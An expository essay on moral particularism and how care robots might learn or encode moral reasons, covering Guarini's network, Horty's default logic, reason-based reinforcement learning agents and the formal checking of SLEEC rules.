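Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that a fact that favours an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or count against it. This view is called holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the term generalists for the opposing camp, who think morality is best understood in terms of principles. Much earlier, Aristotle thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, that "judgment depends on perception".

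Dancy distinguishes extreme holism, which holds that no fact is a reason except in a context, from moderate holism. He accepts the moderate view, which holds that a fact can count for or against an action by default, though the context may cancel or reverse this. A patient's refusal could then normally count against notifying someone, but count in favor of it when the patient is delirious.

Generalists can reply that the principle was merely incomplete. The encyclopedia article *Moral Particularism* describes how someone who accepts killing in self-defence can hold that killing is wrong except in self-defence. A robot's designers can similarly write "a refusal counts against notifying unless the patient is delirious". A particularist may agree that the amended principle gives the right verdict but deny that the principle makes that verdict right. Designers more urgently need to know how many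 exceptions there will be.

Another reply is that the patient's refusal never switched from favoring one action to favoring another. The philosopher Marcello Guarini distinguishes disablers, which stop a fact from counting as a reason, from attenuators, which make it count less, and amplifiers, which make it count more. In these terms, delirium disables the refusal, and sudden confusion is a separate reason to call a nurse, so the verdict changes even though neither reason now favors a different action. This seems the better description of the delirious patient, and an ethicist would repair GenEth's principle to match it, by adding a feature for confusion.

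If the ethicist changes the autonomy score instead, "Respecting autonomy always counts in favour of an action" stays true only because the ethicist has removed the awkward case from what "autonomy" covers. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* makes a similar point about murder. If the word means wrongful killing, even a particularist can accept that murder is always wrong, because the statement is trivial. The more judgement goes into the scores, the less the principle itself guides the decision.

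Guarini also gives a reason to think that a fact can still count for or against an act when other reasons outweigh it. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people behind him will die unless they kill him. In one variation, they only need to wound him gravely, and in another, they only need to ask him to push a little harder. Killing him seems much more like wounding him than like asking him to push. That makes sense if the fact that the act kills him still counts against it, even though saving the others outweighs that fact. If it no longer counted, killing him should seem more like asking him to push.

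Philosophers still disagree about moral particularism. Cecchini, in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, finds the argument from holism unconvincing, while Sukristiono, in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, offers new defences of particularism. But a disabler, which cancels a reason, is as hard for a robot to handle as a reversal, which turns it into a reason for the opposite, because somebody still has to tell the robot that delirium matters.

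### Guarini's network

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. In a 2013 publication, Guarini examined this suggestion using a small network called the Moral Case Classifier.

Guarini trained a network on 59 cases in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, then tested it on 267 others. The network has a vocabulary of six motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent people. It reads a case one phrase at a time, keeps its earlier results in a kind of working memory, and learns to output 1 for permissible and -1 for impermissible. Training went faster when the network had to classify each case as it built up instead of only at the end, and some versions could be trained only this way.

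Guarini used cases modelled on an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought you may disconnect yourself, and she compared this with abortion after rape. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but to forbid killing for the same purpose. He took no position on whether those verdicts are right. After training on four cases of each kind, the network gave the same verdicts on all 33 test cases of each kind.

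To find out what the network was responding to, Guarini gave it fragments of cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill", which it had never been given by itself, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a blank and kept the escape from a burden, it classified the case as permissible. So each factor seemed to have an effect on its own, with killing counting against an act and escape from a burden counting in favour of it.

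Guarini then examined how the network represents each case internally, as the values of 24 units that can be plotted as a point in 24-dimensional space. Revenge, killing and the suffering of innocents tended to move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and escape from a burden moved it the other way. By one measure of distance, killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases, although the network's output was "impermissible". Guarini explains this by saying that each fact keeps its direction throughout but has a different weight at the final step. He argues that the case's position between the two groups would be hard to explain if "killing to escape a burden" counted only as an indivisible whole.

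Guarini argues against extreme holism that if facts had no direction outside the cases in which they occur, a learner would have to store every case separately and would have nothing to apply to the next one. Any system that learns from examples, including GenEth and a person, needs some tendency that carries over to new cases. Dancy's moderate holism allows for this with its default directions, so the argument doesn't refute it. Guarini defends a middle position in which facts keep their directions, subject to a list of enabling and disabling conditions, while their weights vary from case to case.

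This modestly supports the Andersons' lower bounds, because fixed directions described the network's behaviour well even though nothing in its design forced each fact to keep one direction. But Guarini may have had fixed directions in mind when he chose the labels. He also warns that what holds for this simple network may not hold for more complex ones.

The network was also tested only on new combinations of phrases from its training. Guarini acknowledges that it would have trouble with a new concept. Someone without the concept of autonomy, for example, may know that rape and slavery are wrong but not see what they have in common. To use the concept, the network would need retraining, perhaps on all its cases, whereas people often see old cases differently as soon as they learn a new idea. The network couldn't handle the patient's secret any better than GenEth could. Guarini supplied the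 facts of each case in words, so the network never had to work them out from a scene.

### Can anyone write morality down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that no amount of added features will be enough. They wrote about autonomous weapons, but their argument applies to any machine that has to make moral judgements. The blog post Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets it out as follows:

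1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, which means reducing it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise rests on Dancy and on John McDowell's 1979 essay "Virtue and Reason". McDowell held that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will strike us as wrong in some cases. The four patients fit this prediction well. A sentence or two would repair each failure, for instance by adding "unless she is delirious", but McDowell claims that such repairs never end. Guarini asks whether a list of conditions is surveyable, meaning short enough for someone to use in reasoning. The list may well be surveyable for a robot that only gives reminders and reports missed doses, but that is much less likely for a robot that lives with someone for years.

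One can accept this argument without accepting all of particularism, because even many philosophers who believe in principles think that applying them takes judgement. The three designs support this view, since the inputs to each one contain human judgement that the code was supposed to replace. An ethicist graded the daughter's visit, Arkin's group decided that a cemetery was a cultural landmark, and a nurse has to say when a room counts as a different context.

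The post's main objection is to the first premise. With machine learning, programmers don't have to state the principles, because the machine infers them from sample cases. Guarini's network is a small example. The post also mentions copying a human brain in software, and expresses doubt that anyone can say in advance what an artificial system could never do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that they might be mistaken, but insist that their argument, if correct, applies to every future machine.

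In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue*, Groff and Symons (2023) answer the machine-learning reply by arguing that practical wisdom, the ability Aristotle thought a virtuous person uses to see what to do, rests on neither rules nor generalisation. If so, a system that finds patterns in past cases is no closer to practical wisdom than one that follows a rulebook. They may be right about full virtue, but a care robot does not need it. Their view also faces the extreme holist's problem, because if wisdom involves no generalising at all, it is unclear how people get it from experience.

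Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral* that machines that infer explicit principles from cases, as GenEth does, cannot reason morally because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That may limit a machine meant to settle every moral question, but it doesn't explain the failures here, because GenEth's principle needs only a few comparisons of whole numbers to reach a result. The robot left the delirious patient alone because none of the numbers represented her delirium.

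### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also object that a machine that does the right thing does not do it for the right reasons. This objection would stand even if machines chose as well as people do. The three philosophers compare such machines to sociopathic soldiers, who might attack only legitimate targets but whom most people would not want a country to recruit as a matter of policy.

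Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that machines might make fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as misidentifying a target or reacting too late, and that a large enough advantage could outweigh their objection. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier only because his reasons are better. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022) goes further and argues that a machine incapable of acting for a wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

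The same reply works for care up to a point. A patient whose heart drug arrives on time may not be concerned about why the robot called the nurse. She has more cause for concern if the robot also ignores her request for secrecy, because the successes of a system that is right for the wrong reasons don't show where it will go wrong. This is a practical argument for wanting a robot's reasons to carry over to new cases, and it doesn't depend on whether the robot has a mind.

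Whether a robot can act on a moral reason depends on what acting on a reason requires. If a fact only has to be an input that could have changed the choice, the Andersons' robot acts on harm. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser require something more like a human attitude towards the fact. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* requires the ability to step back from one's principles. Someone who treated every moral question as a matter of satisfying prima facie duties, and could never wonder whether satisfying them was right, would fail to make a moral judgement. GenEth can detect conflicting verdicts, but only the ethicist can question whether the duties are the right ones.

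Gudmunsen (2023) takes a position between these in *Artificial Moral Agency*. He argues that an artificial system can in principle respond to moral reasons without being conscious, but that existing kinds of system rely on moral deference, meaning that they take their moral conclusions from someone else, so he doesn't count them as responsible for what they do. All three designs defer. The Andersons' robot defers to ethicists, the governor to the people who wrote its rules, and the norm-learning robot to the nurses on its ward. A hospital would probably want a care robot to defer. But these people can pass on only the conclusions they have already reached, and nobody had reached one about this patient and her son.

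## Can a robot learn the reasons behind a verdict?

A nurse who tells a robot "You should have told me, because she is diabetic" gives it a reason it can apply to other diabetic patients. GenEth gets such reasons only from an ethicist during design, and the norm-learning game records what people demand and how strongly, but not why. Baum's group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence is building software agents that learn from such corrections, using a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty.

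### Reasons as default rules

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) models a reason as a default rule, an if-then statement that can apply to a case and still be overridden by another. In the governor, by contrast, a prohibition always blocks the action when its conditions hold. A theory in Horty's logic consists of the facts of the case, the default rules, and a priority order, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

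Suppose a patient refuses a heart drug. The facts are that she refuses, that missing the dose will harm her, and that the robot cannot both notify the nurse and leave her alone. The theory has two rules:

- Refusal rule: if she refuses, leave her alone.
- Harm rule: if missing the dose will harm her, notify the nurse.

The harm rule ranks higher. The software now looks for a set of rules to act on. Given a candidate set, a rule is binding if it passes three tests:

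1. Its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the set.
2. Those conclusions do not contradict its own conclusion.
3. No higher-ranked rule whose condition holds contradicts it.

A set is acceptable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given that set.

| Candidate set | Rules that are binding given this set | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Harm | No |
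| Refusal | None | No |
| Harm | Harm | Yes |
| Refusal and harm | None | No |

The robot therefore notifies the nurse. If nobody had ranked the rules, either "refusal" alone or "harm" alone would be acceptable. In a later book, Horty develops two logics for such conflicts. In the first, the robot has both obligations and will break one of them, while in the second it only has to do one or the other. Baum and colleagues adopt the second, and their agent picks between the two options at random.

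The ranking compares rules in pairs, so one strong reason for leaving the patient alone defeats any number of weaker reasons for notifying. Malle and Scheutz's robot has the opposite problem because it adds up the forces of norms, so many weak norms can together defeat a strong one. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) treats how several reasons combine as a separate topic.

### When a fact cancels a reason

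Suppose the drug would only make the patient slightly more comfortable. A comfort rule favours notifying the nurse, but it ranks below the refusal rule, so the robot leaves her alone. If she is delirious, her refusal should lose its force, although nothing has outweighed it. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, and Horty extended his logic to cover it. A further rule can have the conclusion that another rule does not apply:

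- Delirium rule: if she is delirious, the refusal rule does not apply.

Because the refusal rule no longer applies, nothing conflicts with the comfort rule, and the robot notifies the nurse. The general refusal rule stays the same for everyone else.

The same method covers the patient who, while well, asked staff to treat any refusal as a sign of relapse. One rule stops her refusal from counting against notifying the nurse, as it ordinarily would, and another requires the robot to notify the nurse when someone who has signed such a request refuses. A refusal can thus count against notifying in one case and for it in another, which the form of the Andersons' principle rules out. So a theory can allow for holism about reasons and still consist of general rules.

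### How an agent learns from "because"

Baum and colleagues add this kind of reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their example is a delivery robot that crosses a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the river, and people in the water, who will drown without help. The agent begins with no moral rules and repeats these steps:

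1. The environment supplies labels for the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is drowning".
2. The reasoning unit finds an acceptable set of rules and derives the robot's obligations from it.
3. A filter removes every action that does not fit those obligations, and the robot chooses the most useful of the rest for its delivery.
4. If the robot still does something wrong, a moral judge names the obligation it missed and the reason for it.
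5. The reasoning unit adds that reason as a rule, if it is new, and ranks it above every rule the robot had just followed.

If the robot waits for someone to leave the bridge while another person drowns, the judge tells it that it should have gone to the rescue because someone was drowning. From then on, the robot ranks the rescue rule above the rule against pushing people off the bridge.

Because the software treats each obligation as a set of actions, it can also find actions that satisfy several obligations at once. Suppose the robot has learned to report a dangerous missed dose and to keep a confidence, and the patient who refuses her heart tablets doesn't want her son told. The robot can report the dose by telling the son or calling the nurse, and it can keep the confidence by calling the nurse or staying silent. Calling the nurse is the only action in both sets, so the robot calls her.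 The three earlier designs would have found this solution only if somebody had prepared it. The method assumes that the robot can recognise a confidence and identify the nurse as an alternative to the son.

Naming the reason also narrows down what the robot should learn. If the software records five facts about a patient, the correction "you should have called me" could be based on any of 31 combinations of them, but adding "because she is diabetic" reduces these to one.

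### What happened on the bridge

Lisa Dargasz built and tested such an agent for her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Most of her tests used a simulated grid of 49 squares. She changed the design so that when the agent has an obligation to achieve something, such as a rescue, a separate neural network trained for that task takes control. An obligation to avoid something still works as a filter.

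The judge was a program containing the rules the agent was supposed to learn. After 100 episodes of feedback, the agent had learned both the rescue rule and the rule against pushing, and it ranked the rescue rule higher. This shows that the update works, but not that the agent can learn from people, whose corrections are less tidy.

For comparison, Dargasz trained a robot with rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. She used a published method to set the weight of the moral rewards so that the highest-scoring behaviour would always put them first. The required weight was 0.53 if the robot always began in the same place, but 3.56 if it could begin anywhere, because it might be one step from its destination when someone needed rescuing.

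Each row of the table covers 1,000 test episodes. In the last two rows, every episode began with a conflict between the two obligations, and a collision had a 50 per cent chance of pushing the person in.

| Agent and setting | Episodes with someone in the water | Successful rescues | People pushed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based, fixed drowning time | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Reward-based, fixed drowning time | 874 | 874 | 0 |
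| Reason-based, 10% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Reason-based, 30% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |

Both agents always delivered the package. The reason-based agent pushed people in only when its obligations conflicted, as its ranking required. The reward-based agent pushed nobody, because it had learned to wait one step for the bridge to clear, which still left time to reach the drowning person. It had also learned where a passer-by would fall and went there beforehand.

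Dargasz reasonably argues that the reward-based agent relied on details of one simulation that a real robot could not count on. When she moved the place where people fell in, the agent's successful rescues dropped to 61 in 791 episodes. The reason-based agent's successful rescues also dropped, to 99 in 396, but she could fix this by retraining only the rescue network, while the reward-based agent needed a new weight and complete retraining.

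Still, waiting one step would have kept both people safe, and the reason-based agent could not take this into account. Its rules contain no probabilities. With a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step, it pushed people in more often than it completed a rescue, and it would have behaved the same way even if rescue had been almost hopeless. Dargasz sees this steadiness as an advantage, because a tiny change in risk should not reverse a moral decision, but she also accepts that a large change sometimes should. A care robot with these rules would treat a 1 per cent risk of harm like a 90 per cent risk if both had the same label.

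Another experiment bears on Scheutz's objection to adding a moral filter to a finished robot. Dargasz trained the delivery network without the filter, on a map where a person permanently blocked one of two bridges. When she switched the filter on and started the robot nearest the blocked bridge, it kept trying to cross there and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. When she trained the network with the filter on, the robot took the other bridge and delivered every time.

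### Who decides what can count as a reason?

The judge can name only a reason that is already among the environment's labels. If no label stands for "she told you this in confidence", the robot cannot use that reason even when a nurse states it. Designers therefore choose the possible reasons in advance, and the robot learns which ones matter and how they rank. Designers also decide which behaviour counts as fulfilling each obligation, though Baum and colleagues hope that a future agent will learn this for itself.

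The simulation gives the robot its labels, whereas a care robot would have to infer from speech and behaviour that a patient is delirious. The agents share this limitation with the governor, which also reasons from facts that other software must supply.

A correction may also fail to change what the robot does. Dargasz's judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the network had learned only not to knock people into the water. The judge's repeated objections had no effect because the robot's rules already matched the judge's. A care robot might similarly learn to protect a patient's privacy and still report her refusal to the nurse in a crowded corridor.

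The agents also leave out Horty's method for cancelling a reason. If a nurse says "you should have called me, because she is delirious", the robot learns a rule for notifying the nurse that outranks the refusal rule. It then calls the nurse when it should, but still treats the patient's refusals as reasons in other situations. If the patient waves away a glass of water, the robot may stop offering it until someone corrects that too.

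Dargasz wants a suitable person or group to take over as judge. She suggests involving ethicists and giving the robot some widely accepted reasons to start with, which would bring the approach closer to the Andersons'.

### Corrections that contradict each other

Suppose the diabetic patient refuses her insulin and the robot leaves her alone. The nurse says the robot should have called her because the patient is diabetic, so the robot now ranks "diabetic" above "refused". The next day the patient refuses a vitamin tablet and the robot calls the nurse. She says it should have left the patient alone because she refused, so the robot now ranks "refused" above "diabetic" as well.

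Both verdicts are sensible, but each rule now defeats the other. Under the three tests above, only the empty set is acceptable, so the robot has no obligation when a diabetic patient refuses something, even insulin, and its filter allows everything. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future research, and Dargasz's programmed judge never gave inconsistent feedback.

The nurse could have avoided the problem by saying "because it was only a vitamin". That reason would have outranked "diabetic" without reversing the earlier ranking. So the person giving the correction has to choose the right reason, and busy nurses will sometimes choose the wrong one.

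Ilaria Canavotto and Horty offer a way to catch such mistakes, and Baum and colleagues drew on their work for the update step. A University of Maryland talk notice, *Ilaria Canavotto / Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (2023), describes their approach as a hybrid way of acquiring and representing normative knowledge. The approach is modeled on common-law courts, where judges build up the law one decision at a time and each decision constrains later ones.

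In this model, the software stores each decision with the facts on both sides, the verdict and the reason for it. The decision ranks that reason above everything on the other side in that case, but doesn't rank it against facts that were absent. The insulin decision, for example, ranks "diabetic" above "refused" but leaves open how "diabetic" compares with "only a vitamin". The software allows a new decision only if it doesn't reverse a recorded ranking. It would accept "because it was only a vitamin" but reject "because she refused", and could then ask the nurse for a better reason.

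If the record is consistent to begin with, every new case has at least one verdict that keeps it consistent. To see why, suppose that in some case neither notifying nor leaving the patient alone were possible:

1. If an earlier decision rules out leaving her alone, it held that some reason for notifying, which is present now, outweighed a group of opposing reasons that includes all those present now.
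2. If another earlier decision rules out notifying, it held that some reason for leaving her alone, also present now, outweighed a group that includes all the present reasons for notifying.
3. Each decision therefore ranks its own reason above the other's, so the record was already inconsistent.

The robot therefore always has at least one answer that doesn't contradict its past decisions. This guarantees only consistency, and a ward that always ignored confused patients could have a consistent record too. In many cases, both verdicts will remain open. The Vienna research fund WWTF supports a project in which Horty, the logician Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Mateis aim to derive complex norms from simple decisions in a similar way. They also want to translate large bodies of rules, such as traffic regulations, into a form that machines can use and explain.

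### A therapist that must sometimes break a confidence

Baum's group has since extended its design to AI agents of almost any kind. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a moral module that derives the permitted types of action, an agent that pursues the task, and a guard that checks the result. The guard resembles Arkin's governor, but the moral module can learn from corrections. If a correction concerns behaviour and not the rules, the system passes it to the part that went wrong. This addresses the problem with the judge on the bridge.

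The rules can also contain variables. For example, "if X is private, protect X" covers both a patient's diagnosis and her location, so a reason learned about one also applies to the other.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. It begins with a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranked rule to follow patients' wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the assistant does nothing. A human adviser tells it that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The assistant then learns a rule to report such dangers and ranks it above the privacy rule.

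The patient then sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene. The rule about the patient's wishes now applies, but nobody has ranked it against the reporting rule, because he expressed no wish the first time. The moral module permits both reporting and not intervening, and the language model chooses between them.

This is cautious learning, because the system doesn't assume that safety always outweighs a patient's wishes. But it leaves the hardest decision to the part of the system whose reasoning is least open to inspection. In the refused-medication case, this would happen the first time a patient refused a drug in circumstances where no one had ranked the reasons. For a choice this serious, the designers could have the system ask a person whenever the ranking doesn't settle the case.

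### What reasons add

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain that learning from rewards alone loses information about moral reasons. A reward is a single number, so it can represent only one respect in which an act is good or bad, while moral reasons come in different kinds that may not combine into a single total. They discuss a toy problem by Abel and colleagues in which a program does not know whether it is ethical to bake three people a cake or to kill them. It learns to ask first and then do whichever act is rewarded given the answer. If that act is killing, then killing the three people is right by the program's only standard.

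Using arguments in training doesn't by itself teach a robot the reasons behind a verdict. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a framework in which several software judges, one for each moral value, weigh arguments for and against what an agent did. Each judge turns its result into a number, and the agent receives only the combined total, so the arguments shape its behaviour without being passed on to it.

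Knoks and Slavkovik also point out that people can agree on a reason without agreeing on the theory behind it. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept the fact that people are dying as a reason to donate to a medical charity, but disagree about why it is one. This makes reasons practical for a ward to teach, since its staff would not have to agree on a moral theory.

So far, the evidence that reasons help a robot in new cases comes mainly from the structure of the logic and from Dargasz's simulations. She compared her agent with one trained on rewards, not with one given the same corrections without reasons, so her results do not show how much the reasons themselves helped. None of these projects reports a trial on a physical robot or with patients. Jahn and colleagues have proof-of-concept software for reinforcement learning and for language models, and they plan to study whether the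 system can learn from real human overseers.

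## Can rules for care robots be written with their exceptions and checked?

The agents that Baum's group builds add a rule only after a person tells them about a mistake. Researchers at the University of York, the University of Toronto and elsewhere try to find the exceptions before the robot meets a patient. They ask lawyers, ethicists, carers and engineers to write rules of the form "when X, do Y, unless Z", and run software that searches the rules for faults. They call these SLEEC rules because the underlying norms are social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The "unless" clause lets one consideration override another in a specified situation, whereas in Arkin's original governor a prohibition always takes precedence.

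### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out the method for a robot that helps people get dressed at home. They start with a broad list of principles, including Ross's seven duties, the bioethical principle of respect for autonomy, laws, professional codes and social customs. A single principle can lead to very different rules. Respect for dignity, for example, might mean using a patient's preferred title, letting her make her own tea, or helping her into religious clothing.

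A robot cannot act on "autonomy" directly, so Townsend and colleagues choose a proxy, something the robot can detect or do that stands in for the principle. Their proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which the robot obtains through voice recognition. This makes the principle usable but also narrows it, since a patient who says yes only to stop the robot asking has still assented. They accept that rules about privacy, too, will not capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

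Each proxy yields a simple first rule. The group looks for concerns that the rule raises, decides which consideration should prevail, and writes an exception. The longer rule then goes through the same questions, until nobody raises a further concern. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the rule for the curtains with two exceptions:

1. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. This respects her autonomy.
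2. Unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why. This protects her privacy.
3. Unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

An exception can raise a new concern. The robot has to recognise distress to apply the third line, and Townsend and colleagues point out that there may be a legal duty to tell users when a robot uses emotion recognition.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) apply the method to refused medication in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. They separate critical drugs, such as insulin, from non-critical ones, such as a vitamin tablet, a distinction the Andersons' eldercare robot could not make. In their example, the robot accepts a patient's refusal of a non-critical drug until the refusals reach a set maximum, and then it tells a human supervisor. This exception depends on the number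 of refusals, and the moral reason for it is not stated. Repeated refusals may be a sign that something is wrong, but they may also mean that the patient doesn't want the vitamin.

They also warn against always ranking preventing harm above respecting autonomy, because the harm may be negligible and the violation of autonomy serious. GenEth's medication principle has that flaw, and an "unless" clause can fix it for any case that somebody thinks of.

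### Which exception wins?

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for people with diabetes. The mealtime rule has three exceptions. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her.

- Unless she is asleep, in which case it wakes her gently, and alerts a nurse if this takes more than five minutes.
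- Unless she is in REM sleep, in which case it lets her sleep and informs a nurse.
- Unless she is at risk of hypoglycaemia, meaning dangerously low blood sugar, in which case it alerts a nurse.

In the formal version, an exception takes effect only if the conditions of all the earlier exceptions also hold. The risk of hypoglycaemia therefore triggers the alert only when the patient is in REM sleep. If she is awake and at risk, the robot reminds her to eat. If she is in lighter sleep, it may spend five minutes trying to wake her before it alerts anyone. The people who approved the rule probably did not want this.

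The exercise rule has the same problem. Under its last exception, the robot suspends the session and alerts a nurse if the exercises have caused a physical problem, but only after the patient has fallen short on repetitions and the robot has encouraged him. If a patient completes every repetition but hurts himself, the robot shows him the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not stop a session over a passing lack of motivation, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main software. Neither reason explains why the rule doesn't check for physical problems when the patient finishes the exercises.

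*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule language that treats stacked exceptions differently. The last exception whose condition holds decides the outcome, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Under this reading, a nurse would hear about every at-risk patient who wasn't ready to eat.

The same rule can have different results in the two languages. Suppose a ward writes "when a patient refuses a drug, leave her alone, unless the drug is critical, in which case notify the nurse, unless she is delirious, in which case notify the nurse", and a delirious patient refuses a comfort drug, which is not critical. The robot notifies the nurse in Calinescu and colleagues' language, but leaves the patient alone in De Sanctis and colleagues' version, where the delirium clause applies only to critical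 drugs.

Some earlier formal versions treated "unless" as "or", which causes trouble when a rule has two or more exceptions. "The robot opens the curtains, or she is undressed, or she is distressed" allows the curtains to stay closed if she is undressed but not distressed. Splitting the rule into "it opens them or she is undressed" and "it opens them or she is distressed" requires the robot to open them in that case. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* identifies this mismatch and recommends the nested structure instead. That structure is consistent, but the people who write the rules need to know which reading the software uses.

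### What the software looks for

Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate the checks on ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook and calls for help in an emergency. The developers chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Two of the rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
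- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose she falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the fall rule forbids one until the fourth. One proposed fix is to cut the ban to one minute, which always leaves the robot time to call afterwards. The two rules are then consistent, but if the alarm sounds just after she refuses, the robot still has to wait out the rest of the minute. The checker accepts this because some course of action obeys both rules. A person would think that the fire cancels the ban, and Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in their sketch of the robot's running software.

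The other fault is that an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help. The repair limits the ban to people who respond. This requires a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting an answer. The Andersons' ethicist had to think of the patient who fell silent. Here a tool found the gap, but only because someone had already listed helping an unresponsive person as something the robot must be able to do.

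The tool translates the rules into logic and searches for sequences of events that fit them. It can find four kinds of fault:

- **Conflict:** in some situation, no way of continuing obeys every rule.
- **Redundancy:** no sequence breaks one particular rule while obeying the others. If one rule makes the robot signal when a user asks for open curtains, and another makes it open them within 20 minutes of the signal, a third rule requiring it to open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing.
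- **Insufficiency:** a sequence obeys every rule and still includes something that the group had listed as bad.
- **Over-restriction:** no sequence that obeys the rules achieves one of the robot's listed purposes.

Many conflicts arise only in an unusual combination of circumstances. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one in which a user whose assessed risk is high asks the system to stop monitoring her vital signs, asks for privacy, and does not consent to the system escalating the matter.

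### What it found in 233 rules

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on nine systems, including a forest drone, a self-driving car and several care systems. Eight people wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand before the software checked them. The table shows the genuine faults the software found in four health and care systems and in all nine systems together.

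| System | Rules | Exceptions | Conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictions | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI home assistant | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wearable health monitor | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hospital triage system | 26 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| All nine systems | 233 | 111 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 |

These add up to 68 faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The software also raised six false alarms, all about gaps. It took less than a minute per system. Each conflict depended on particular values of only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the software could vary, so a careful reader could easily miss it. The group added a rule in 60 per cent of the repairs.

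This is good evidence that people overlook faults in rules they have written and reviewed, but weaker evidence that the repaired rules are good. The eight rule-writers co-wrote the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the tool. The study had no comparison group working without the tool. The rule-writers were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, and none took part as a nurse or a patient.

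This kind of search handles new combinations of known features better than the three earlier designs do, because the software tries combinations that nobody had in mind. A similar search over the Andersons' medication principle would find the pairs of actions that each beat the other. But this kind of search can't discover a feature that nobody has recorded, because it finds gaps by comparing the rules with a list of concerns that people write.

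In 2022, Townsend and colleagues described specifying a principle as inherently incomplete, and in 2025 they wrote that their framework does not guarantee that the group has found every exception. So they don't dispute McDowell's claim that the repairs never end. Calinescu and colleagues list a formal criterion for when to stop as an open problem.

De Sanctis and colleagues define a robot's state as "ethics-respectful" when none of its rules is triggered, assuming that the rules are complete. Their privacy rule applies when a person asks for the patient's data, so it would not be triggered if the robot were about to tell a patient's son about her illness without being asked. Unless another rule applied, the robot would still count as ethics-respectful.

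### Proving that the robot obeys

A separate check is needed to show that a robot follows the rules. Engineers describe the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language with an exact mathematical meaning. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events the model allows, then compares this model with the rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the engineers had mistakenly let the robot put its current task ahead of an emergency. The checker found a sequence in which a person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients and the call goes out five minutes later, a minute over the limit. Other tools can generate the robot's code from a model that has passed, which makes the finished robot less likely to differ from the model.

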